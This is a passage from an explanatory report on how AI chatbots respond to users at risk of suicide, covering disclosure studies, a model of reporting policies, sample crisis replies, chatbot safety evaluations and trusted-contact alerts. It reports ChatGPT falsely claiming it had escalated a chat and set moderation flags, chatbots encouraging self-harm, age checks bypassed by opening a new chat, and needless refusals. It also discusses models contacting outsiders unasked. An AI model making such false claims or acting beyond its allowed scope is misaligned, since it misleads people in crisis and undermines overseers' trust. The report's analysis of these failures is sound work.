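The 2017 study also suggests that conversation itself leads people to disclose more. Lucas's team asked 24 members of the US National Guard, just back from Afghanistan, about three symptoms of PTSD. They reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, which went into their military records, 0.33 on an anonymous form, and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer. In a second group, 126 current and former service members reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

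Lucas and colleagues attribute the gap to the interviewer's ability to build rapport. But everyone filled in the anonymous form before the interview, and the interviewer let people answer in their own words, so either could explain part of the gap. If rapport does matter, people may tell a warm chatbot things they would not type into an anonymous web form.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

People who use chatbots for support mostly talk about not wanting to burden others, and only sometimes about avoiding the authorities. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts. The users said they had no access to a professional, didn't want to burden anyone and wanted to avoid stigma. They had all chosen AI and had all joined the study through one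 mental health charity's website or newsletter, so their accounts cannot show how common these reasons are.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions of 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. 62.4% of them gave not wanting to burden or worry someone as a reason, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if she went into hospital.

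When the participants had to choose their most important reason, 49.0% chose one involving other people, such as being a burden or being judged. Only 5.9% chose distrust or fear of the health system. A promise never to call the police would therefore address the main worry of only a small minority. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid worrying a sister might object as much to the service messaging her as to it calling the police.

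In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, more respondents found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with friends (68%) or parents (61%) than with a chatbot (51%) or psychologists (37%), according to Marianas Variety's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. In the United States, HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of the 12-to-21-year-olds who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody that they do so, though they may have told someone about the problem itself.

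Anonymity can matter to callers even when nobody is likely to send an ambulance. Thomson and Crossland (2013) interviewed 908 callers for *Callers' attitudes and experiences of UK breastfeeding helpline support* and list anonymity and confidentiality among the themes. Callers had to leave a name and number to take part, and fewer than half of those who got through did so. The callers who cared most about staying anonymous were probably among those who weren't interviewed.

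### Hiding suicidal thoughts for fear of what follows

The clearest measurement of how possible consequences affect disclosure comes from the military. Anestis and Green (2015), in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, asked 789 members of the US National Guard about current suicidal thoughts twice. The soldiers knew that their answers to one set of questions could lead to a referral to mental health staff on site, and that nobody would pass on their answers to the other. On the private questions, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts. On the questions that could lead to a referral, 6.0% did:

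6.0 ÷ 9.4 ≈ 0.64

By this rough measure, the prospect of a referral cut disclosure by about a third, but individual soldiers' answers were inconsistent in both directions. Of those who admitted suicidal thoughts privately, 61.5% denied them when a referral was possible. But 39.0% of those who admitted them when a referral was possible denied them privately, where they had less to lose. Fear cannot easily explain those private denials, so some of the inconsistency must come from the questions or from careless answers. The researchers also did not vary the order of the two sets of questions.

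Civilians hide suicidal thoughts too. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported such thoughts in an app denied them to a telephone interviewer less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but speaking to a live listener may also have made them less willing to admit the thoughts, as in the experiment with the virtual interviewer.

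In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent named practical consequences outside therapy, above all being forced into hospital. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were smaller or more controllable.

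Many of these clients expected to be hospitalized for even mild suicidal thoughts, and Blanchard and Farber suspect that some overestimated the risk. They recommend that therapists explain clearly what does and does not lead to hospitalization. All 66 clients had concealed something, so the study cannot show how common concealment is. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 31% of respondents had misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy.

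*Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* draws on interviews with patients who attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire at a health care visit. One reason they gave for the denial was fear of what would happen if they told the truth, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). Some of the patients may have answered the questionnaire honestly and become suicidal later.

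Young people may have an extra reason to hide suicidal thoughts from a professional, who may tell their parents. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional. In the survey, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. The figure does not show how many feared that their parents would be told, but a company that alerts parents should expect some teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts from its chatbot.

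### No direct test on chatbot users

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures what chatbot users disclose after being told that a company may report their chats. A company could compare how often users mention suicide before and after it announces a reporting policy. But news coverage of the announcement, or a new version of the model, could also change the numbers.

The most closely related experiment was about privacy controls. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant was shown four of nine privacy controls. For each one, they imagined a new chatbot with that control and rated how the control would change their willingness to confide in the chatbot.

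Of the nine options, the ability to delete conversations got the best ratings. A chatbot that needed no login, the option closest to anonymous use, rated clearly lower, with about half the odds of a more favourable rating. A control labelled "anonymous chat" rated about as well as deletion, but it only kept a conversation out of the account's history, much like ChatGPT's temporary chats.

The participants' comments help explain why some didn't prefer a chatbot without a login. For 110 of them, safety meant that nobody could trace the conversation to them. But 121 thought an account kept their conversations locked away, so a chatbot without a login sounded less secure to them. They often worried about people who could pick up their device, such as a nosy partner or friend, rather than about remote hackers. One participant liked being able to delete chats because too much honesty about one's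 struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house". The participants were reacting to imagined chatbots and were not in crisis when they answered, so their comments are weak evidence of what Dana would do.

Varadarajan and colleagues asked more directly about intervention by having participants rank six replies a chatbot could give to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The researchers scored how far each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over further conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handoff were thus close to indifferent on average. Opinion among all participants was split, with 21.8% ranking an immediate connection to a human first and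 24.8% ranking it last.

### How much silence a reporting policy can afford

A simple model shows how these losses weigh against the help that reporting makes possible. It covers suicidal users only, and measures every benefit as a fall in a user's chance of serious harm. Let:

- *t* be the benefit of talking to the chatbot alone
- *q* be the chance that the service detects the danger
- *L* be locatability, the chance that it can get help to the user in time
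- *b* be the net benefit of that help when it arrives
- *s* be the share of users who still disclose once they know about the policy

If the service never reports, everyone who would disclose gets *t*. If it does report, only the share *s* discloses, but each of them gets *t* plus a chance of being found and helped. Reporting does more good when:

s × (t + qLb) > t

or, rearranged:

s > t ÷ (t + qLb)

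In this example with invented numbers, talking lowers the chance of serious harm by 5 percentage points (*t* = 0.05), the service detects 60% of cases (*q* = 0.6), and help lowers the chance by another 10 points (*b* = 0.10). The table shows what happens as users become harder to find.

| Locatability (*L*) | Average benefit per user who discloses | Share who must still disclose | Users out of 1,000 who can fall silent |
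|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.104 | 48% | 519 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 89% | 107 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 0 |

When users are harder to locate, a smaller drop in disclosure is enough to make a reporting policy do more harm than good. If a service can find half of its users in time, the policy does more good than harm even if more than a third of them stop disclosing. If it can find only one in ten, the policy does more harm than good once about 11% stop. If it can't find anyone, the policy has no benefit and does harm whenever it stops a user from disclosing.

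The National Guard figure of 64% is a rough guide to how many people might still disclose. If that share did, reporting would be justified on the invented numbers only at a locatability above about 0.47, so it would be narrowly justified at 0.5 and far from justified at 0.1. The real share among chatbot users could be higher, because soldiers worry about their careers, or lower, because a chatbot user can switch to another service in seconds.

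False alarms raise the bar further. Suppose that, averaged over everyone who discloses, unnecessary visits do harm equal to 0.01 on the same scale. At a locatability of 0.5, the share who must still disclose then rises from 62.5% to 71%:

0.05 ÷ (0.08 − 0.01) ≈ 0.71

A service that can rarely locate its users will also send fewer responders to people who do not need them, so false alarms should do less harm overall. Some harm will remain, because responders may go to the wrong address. If false alarms do more harm than reports do good, reporting is worse than not reporting, even if the prospect of being reported does not stop anyone from speaking openly.

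### Whether talking to a chatbot helps

The result depends heavily on *t*, which nobody has measured. At a locatability of 0.5, halving *t* to 0.025 lowers the required share to 45%, while doubling it to 0.10 raises the share to 77%. If talking to the chatbot did no good, people would lose nothing by staying silent, and reporting would be the better policy however few people still disclosed.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of users said their conversations with chatbots were often or very often helpful, and 3.0% said they were often or very often harmful. But 54.0% had seen a chatbot do at least one of three risky things: encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others, or reinforce a groundless belief. Among people with active suicidal thoughts, the share was 66.7%. The survey excluded people who had given up on chatbots more than a year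 earlier, which probably made the results more positive.

The public is more sceptical. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 US adults, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026), more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who turn to them for support than thought chatbots help them. These are opinions about other people's experiences, so they provide little evidence about *t*.

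Chat logs provide direct evidence of how models respond. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The logs come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, so the 9.9% figure is probably too high for ordinary users, but it still shows that *t* can be negative for some people. Scaring these people out of disclosing such thoughts would protect them only by accident, so the obvious remedy is a safer model.

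### Who falls silent, and where they go

In the model, the people who stop disclosing are a random sample. If those in most danger are the first to stop, the policy will miss the users it could have helped most, and the share who still disclose will make it look better than it is. This is plausible because high-risk participants were lukewarm about handoffs. The service may also be able to locate fewer users, because a worried user can log out or use an invented name and keep talking.

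Others may keep talking but disguise what they mean. Campbell (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, notes that adolescents often ask for advice about an imaginary friend when the problem is their own. These users still get some of the benefit of talking, but the service is less likely to detect the danger, so *q* falls while the number of conversations stays the same.

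People who fall silent also get no benefit in the model, although some will turn to a friend or a crisis line instead. If these alternatives are worth 0.02 on average, the required share at a locatability of 0.5 drops from 62.5% to 50%. People who turn instead to an unmonitored open-weight AI model may get much the same benefit from talking, but no service can send them help.

The least certain number may be *b*, since researchers know so little about how people fare after active rescue. If help does less good than assumed, it takes fewer people staying silent to make the policy fail.

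People respond to what they believe the policy is, even if they are wrong. OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a user who has read only that the company reports people may assume that it does. Users who assume this would disclose less, and the company would still be unable to send anyone help. Explaining clearly what leads to a report could restore some of those disclosures, as Blanchard and Farber propose for therapy. It would not reassure everyone, since Kwesi and colleagues found that 16.7% of their participants thought no privacy control offered meaningful protection.

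None of these studies asked people thinking about hurting someone else whether they would keep quiet. The same formula could apply to these people, but most of the benefit of a report would go to the potential victim, and far more of the alarms would be false. Research on homicide rates after duty-to-warn laws is more relevant to whether they would keep quiet than any survey of suicidal users.

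## What a model should say and do when it does not know who is speaking

A model can reply using only the conversation, so if a person in crisis is logged out and gives no name or address, the reply may be the only help they get that night.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, like Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When a user is logged out, the model has only the current conversation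 to work from.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new spec similar in practice to the old one. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An ambiguous message from a stranger is often a difficult case.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an October 2025 update that extended the company's guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania. Under the update, models should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis, and should avoid replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

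Anthropic adds a safeguard outside the model's reply. A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner when it finds them. The banner's helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified list of services in more than 170 countries. A novelist may see the banner too, but can ignore it. OpenAI, by contrast, trains ChatGPT itself to refer users to helplines.

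Age is harder to handle than location, because a wrong guess changes the whole tone of a reply. OpenAI predicts age from account history, which a logged-out user lacks. It wants its models to refuse to role-play self-harm with teenagers or help them hide it, and to encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. When the risk is imminent, the models should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. A model can follow most of this advice without knowing Dana's age. It can ask "Is there someone at home you trust?" rather than "Can you wake your mum?", because the first question is reasonable whether Dana is fifteen or fifty.

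Anthropic restricts Claude.ai to adults, but Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude's age checks appeared inconsistently and that users could avoid them by starting a new chat. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could also get detailed information about harmful substances by opening another. If warning signs don't carry over between chats, the model can't take them into account, even when the user is signed in.

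### Choosing one reply for everyone who might be writing

Someone with no chat history might ask a chatbot, "Can you help me write a letter for my family to read after I'm gone?" They may be making a will, dying of cancer, working on a novel or planning suicide tonight. Verifying their name would not reveal the reason for the request.

The model can instead imagine everyone who might plausibly send those words in that setting, and choose the reply that works best across the whole group. For each possible reply, it multiplies the number of people of each kind by how much the reply would help or harm them, then adds up the results:

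total = (number not suicidal × effect on each) + (number suicidal × effect on each)

The table applies this to 1,000 senders. The effects are invented numbers on a scale where 1 is the value of a useful answer to an ordinary request.

| Reply | Effect on each other sender | Effect on each suicidal sender | Total if 10 are suicidal | Total if 100 are suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the letter | 1 | −100 | −10 | −9,100 |
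| Help, and ask about suicide | 0.9 | 50 | 1,391 | 5,810 |
| Ask about suicide before helping | 0.5 | 80 | 1,295 | 8,450 |
| Refuse and give a helpline number | −0.5 | 10 | −395 | 550 |

If 10 of the 1,000 senders are suicidal, it is best for the model to help with the letter and ask about suicide in the same reply. If more than about 13 are, it should ask first. An earlier remark in the chat about not needing to pay next month's rent could easily raise the number above 13. If fewer than about one sender in 1,500 is suicidal, asking does more harm than good, so a model should not ask everyone who wants a cake recipe about suicide.

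Refusing is a bad response in both cases because it turns away a dying parent who has asked for ordinary help and gives the suicidal sender a phone number but no conversation.

The method makes the assumptions visible, but designers still have to estimate the numbers. Nobody has measured how many people who send such a message are suicidal, and two careful designers could disagree about the effects. Adding up effects can also let small benefits to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few. A company may therefore want a fixed rule as well, such as never helping with a goodbye letter once the user has said they plan to die.

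The same reasoning applies to claims that a model cannot check. The model should readily accept claims that call for more care and give little weight to claims that would remove a safeguard. If a user says they are fifteen, believing them does little harm even if the claim is false, because an adult loses only some detail or frankness. If a user says they are a nurse and asks which medicines are dangerous together, believing a false claim could lead to a death, and someone in crisis can make that claim as easily as a nurse can.

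### A worked conversation

Dana's message about intending to die before it gets light is much less ambiguous. Suppose again that Dana is logged out. The wording below is invented, but most of the steps resemble those a 988 counsellor takes.

The model starts with what Dana has said: "I'm glad you told me. You're thinking about ending your life tonight, and that sounds like an awful lot of pain to be alone with." The second sentence names the danger. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), one criterion clinicians use to judge such replies is whether they identify the specific risk, which vague sympathy followed by a phone number doesn't do.

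The model then asks how immediate the danger is: "Have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight? Do you think you might act in the next few minutes?" If Dana has already done something, the model first urges Dana to call emergency services at once, tell the operator where they are, and get help from anyone within earshot.

Dana has already mentioned dying, but many users only hint at it. Someone who writes that everybody would be better off without them needs a direct question, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" People often worry that asking will plant the idea. Judd and colleagues cite research on clinical settings which found that it does not and may even reduce suicidal thoughts.

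The model next asks Dana, "Which country are you in? I'm asking so I can give you a number that works there." It gives the reason because someone who is afraid of the police may take a question about location as an attempt to trace them. It needs only the country and doesn't ask for an address, which it couldn't pass to anyone. It also asks whether somebody is nearby. Dana can wake a flatmate without telling the chatbot the flatmate's name or where they live, which mostly avoids the problem of not knowing where Dana is.

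If Dana names a country, the model offers one suitable service and mentions a text or chat option, since Dana may not be able to speak aloud. It might also suggest a first sentence, which some people find the hardest: "You could just say, 'I'm thinking about suicide and I don't know how to start.'"

The model then asks Dana to put some distance between themselves and anything they might use to hurt themselves, or to have someone else look after it for now. It can do this without naming a method or asking for details. The safety plans that Anthropic offers in Claude also include making a person's surroundings safer, but the company advises people to make a full plan when they feel steadier, so this one step is enough at two in the morning.

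The model then offers to stay, saying, "I can keep talking with you while you get in touch with them. Will you tell me what they say?" This gives Dana a reason to come back to the chat and keeps the plan centred on the human helper.

If Dana refuses to say where they are, the model can accept that and give the numbers for a few likely countries, plus an international directory for the rest. It shouldn't announce a location guessed from Dana's connection, because a correct guess would alarm Dana and a wrong one wouldn't help. It would do better to ask what worries Dana about saying. If Dana is worried that police might turn up, the model can truthfully explain that crisis lines differ in their rules about sending help without consent. The rest of the conversation doesn't depend on knowing the country. Dana can still wake the flatmate, put distance between themselves and danger, and keep typing.

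### How current models reply

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond when a user turns down help. Each of the 2,550 scripted conversations, run in September 2026, began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service, the scripted user refused, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

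Every conversation included a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, and nearly all the first referrals named a specific service. The chatbots differed widely after the user's first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through nearly all ten refusals. The table gives results for seven of the 17 chatbots.

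| Chatbot | Chats still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that advised distance from means | Chats that returned to the referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 78.7% |
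| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 64.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked and usually returned to the referral later, but it dropped the subject of outside help after one "no thanks". A good crisis counsellor would not respond in either way. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support (correlation −0.80), which could suit someone who wants to avoid other people.

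Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after a user refused it, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. This question is especially useful when the user is unidentified, because the obstacle may be a fear of being traced, which the model can discuss.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer model persisted less. In both OpenAI pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. Less persistence is not necessarily worse, since Nepal's team could not say how persistent a chatbot ought to be and measured no effect on behaviour. Their simulated user also refused in the same words every time, whereas a real user might soften. They tested the models through an API, without the extra instructions that a consumer app may add.

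In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested public apps instead. They ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with six invented users from Singapore who were thinking about suicide or planning it. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours such as glorifying suicide, minimising the danger or taking the place of professional care.

| App or model | Chats with at least five harmful behaviours |
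|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps, which play a friend, partner or other character, did badly with every character, and the one posing as a therapist had the highest rate. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations, but all its chats with users planning suicide contained at least five harmful behaviours. GPT-5.5 improved at that stage, from 23.3% to 10.0%.

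The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Six experts checked the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's labels for the conversations. Two of them disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users moved from thoughts to plans. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Replika and Claude Sonnet 5.

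The older study by Judd and colleagues used only human raters. In July 2025, 43 US clinicians and trainees played fictional clients and rated 829 replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always showed empathy, but only 14% of its replies invited the person to keep talking. By the seventh message, an invitation was only 16% as likely as at the start. By contrast, all but the three most persistent chatbots in Nepal's study offered to continue in at least 82.5% of replies after a refusal.

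A service can improve these replies without learning anything more about its users. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a safety layer that checks each message for danger and, if it confirms a risk, gives the model a written protocol to follow. Based on ratings by five psychologists, the estimated chance of a proportionate safety response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. These figures combine self-harm with threats to others. The researchers work for Sword Health and were testing its system. The uncertainty is wide, especially for GPT-5-chat, but the gain for Qwen is too large to be explained by chance.

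### Whether to end the conversation

Some people would prefer that a chatbot stop talking once a user mentions suicide, either by showing a helpline number and closing the chat or by blocking further messages on the subject. The results for companion apps are a good argument for this. If an app is likely to glorify suicide several times in twenty turns, each further turn is a risk, and no trained person is there to notice when it happens. A chatbot that is always available may also make it easier to put off calling anyone. Illinois has gone further by prohibiting AI from providing mental health services, and Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

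Judd and colleagues argue that withdrawing from the conversation is itself a hazard. Someone who has finally told a chatbot what they could not tell the people around them may take its sudden silence as rejection and be less willing to try again. The study measured the model's replies, not how users felt, so the harm remains a prediction. The prediction is plausible because many people choose chatbots to avoid being judged or burdening others.

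The case against closing the chat is even stronger when the user is anonymous. A company can still email a signed-in user the next day, but if it closes Dana's logged-out session, it loses its only way to reach Dana. Dana may then ring the helpline, but may also open an app with no safeguards.

Much of the risk comes from particular activities, which a model can refuse while continuing the conversation. It can stop a role-play about dying or decline to polish a goodbye letter, and still ask whether the user is safe. If an app's model can't do this reliably, the better remedy is to replace the model, but closing the chat may be the lesser harm provided that the app first connects the user to a person.

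### Not claiming to have called anyone

A model that stays in the conversation must not pretend to be doing more than talking. ChatGPT pretended to in the 2025 case that Adler analysed. The man wanted OpenAI to fix the chatbot's behaviour for other users; he was not reporting a suicidal crisis. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When the man asked for proof, it told him that the chat had automatically set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually.

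ChatGPT had no way to start a human review and no access to the system that flags conversations for OpenAI's staff. Language models produce text that fits the situation, and "I've escalated this" is what a customer service agent would probably write.

A similar sentence could be fatal for Dana, who might wait for an ambulance that nobody has called. Someone who fears the police might leave a safe place to avoid them. Even a vaguer claim such as "I'm letting someone know" is dangerous when the model has no one to tell.

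OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026. According to Newsroom America, the October revision describes honesty as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. In Dana's case, a truthful model might write, "I can't call anyone for you, so I'd like to help you reach someone yourself."

If Dana asks whether anyone else will see the conversation, it would also be dishonest for the model to promise secrecy if the company's reviewers can read flagged chats. The model usually doesn't know whether software has flagged the conversation, but it can say that staff may review some conversations and that it doesn't know whether they will read this one. Inside another company's app, the model may not know the review policy unless the app's maker has included it in the instructions. Makers should include it, because a model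 without this information may invent a policy.

### Whether a model should contact outsiders itself

Some models can now send emails, make bookings and use a web browser on a user's behalf. If Dana were writing to one of these, it might be able to message their sister without waiting for a reviewer, and the time saved could keep Dana alive. It might also be able to find out from Dana's calendar which hotel they were in.

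OpenAI's stated rules discourage the model from doing this unasked. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has instructed models with tools to act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, to prefer reversible actions, and to minimise and disclose irreversible ones. A message telling a sister that Dana is suicidal can't be undone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that models should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. These are general rules, not a policy on suicide.

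The word "implicitly" is somewhat open to interpretation, so a defender of rescue could argue that someone who tells an assistant they are about to die has implicitly asked it to get help. 988 uses this argument from ambivalence, but it is weaker here because Dana chose a general-purpose assistant rather than a crisis line.

There are practical objections too. The sister may be asleep, or the person the model picks may be the one Dana is afraid of. A false alarm would reach the family before any human had checked it. If the model can call emergency services on its own, strangers could also misuse it. Because the model can't verify an address any more than it can verify Dana's name, an unidentified user could claim to be suicidal, type an enemy's address and have armed police sent there.

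A model can still act when Dana asks it to. It can offer to write to the sister, show Dana the message and send it once Dana agrees. A company can also build its own procedure for alerting someone the user has chosen, in which case the company, not the model, has decided when to act.

The hardest case is when a user writes that they have begun a suicide attempt and then stops answering, and the model has an address and a way to call for help. Most people in the model's position would call. If a company wants its model to do the same, it should write that exception into its rules and tell users about it before a crisis occurs.

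## Bringing in family, friends or emergency services for a user at risk of suicide

When a user at risk of suicide stops answering, a model can do little more, but someone who knows the user can phone them or knock on their door. AI companies have mostly chosen to alert relatives and friends, and have been reluctant to call emergency services.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

Suppose that Dana had set up OpenAI's Trusted Contact in the spring. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, it would have worked like this:

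1. Dana enters their sister's name and email address in ChatGPT's settings and ticks a consent box. A phone number is optional, but OpenAI recommends adding one.
2. OpenAI sends the sister an invitation that includes Dana's name and email address. If she does not accept within a week, the feature stays off and OpenAI tells Dana to choose someone else.
3. Months later, software flags one of Dana's conversations, and ChatGPT warns Dana that OpenAI may notify the sister.
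4. Trained reviewers read the conversation, with a target of under an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the sister gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT itself. It names Dana, says that suicide came up and asks her to get in touch, but quotes nothing from the chat.

Dana always gets a warning before her sister is notified. If ChatGPT has not shown the notice in step 3, nobody reviews the conversation for this purpose and her sister is not notified. After the warning, Dana can write to her sister first. Someone who does not want help can instead remove the contact, and OpenAI's instructions mention no waiting period. But OpenAI tells contacts when they have been removed, and a worried sister might then call Dana.

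OpenAI doesn't need Dana's legal name, because Dana's sister knows whose account it is even if it is under a nickname. Dana still gives up some anonymity, since OpenAI now has the contact details of a close relative who could identify Dana. OpenAI says it may share information about trusted contacts with authorities when the law requires it or safety makes it necessary.

Dana agreed only to hear from a sister, but the alert may still lead to a police visit. OpenAI's sample message advises the contact to call emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety. According to 988's figures, most dispatches that followed a call about someone else were made without that person's agreement.

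### Where advance consent fails

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR in September 2026 that the company had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but did not say how many people had set it up. When an NPR producer opened a new account, ChatGPT never mentioned the feature. When she asked about it directly in a voice conversation, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

Enrolment limits the feature more than the speed or accuracy of the review does. Suppose that 5% of users at risk have an active contact, that OpenAI detects and confirms 60% of cases, and that half of the contacts respond in time. Out of 1,000 users at risk, the number who get help is:

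1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15

Perfect detection would raise that to 25. Raising enrolment to 30% without improving detection would raise it to 90.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest it to someone already in distress. A suggestion at that point could help in a later crisis, but probably not the same night, because the contact must first notice and accept the invitation.

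Unlike a general reporting policy, an opt-in feature gives users who never enrol no reason to hide suicidal thoughts. Any loss of openness should occur mainly among enrolled users, who are also the ones the feature can help. With the invented numbers used earlier for the effect of reporting on disclosure, a service that can reach half of its users in time does more good than harm if at least 62.5% of them keep talking about suicidal thoughts. The share seems likely to be at least that high among people who chose their own contact, though nobody has measured it.

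Some people at high risk may never choose a contact. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and that those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to enrol. People who talk openly about these thoughts may find it easier. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said members of her peer support groups had asked for a contact they could set up in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

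The feature does not always cover enrolled users. OpenAI does not offer it in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Edu, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account has no contact there. People can also switch between several accounts with separate settings, and a contact named on one would not protect them when they write from another. In September, the feature did not cover voice conversations either. If Dana logs out before writing, OpenAI has no contact to alert.

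The contact may also be asleep or abroad. Each account can have only one contact, so OpenAI has nobody else to try. If Dana's sister changes her phone number, Dana has to remove her and invite her again, and the feature is off until her sister accepts.

An unsafe contact is worse than an absent one. A controlling partner may have insisted on being the contact, or a trusted partner may have since become violent. That partner would then learn from the alert that Dana is vulnerable. Dana can remove the partner as a contact, but the removal notice could start a fight. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting users pause alerts without notifying the contact.

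### How three companies alert parents

When the user is a teenager, companies alert a parent, whom the teenager may not have freely chosen as a contact. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and either can unlink them, but the parent is told if the teenager does. Safety alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but parents cannot read the teenager's conversations.

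In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for parents who supervise their teenager's account, covering the teenager's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. The alerts started in four countries, and Good Morning America reported that Meta planned to expand them worldwide by the end of the year. Earlier in 2026, Meta's Instagram had begun alerting supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026).

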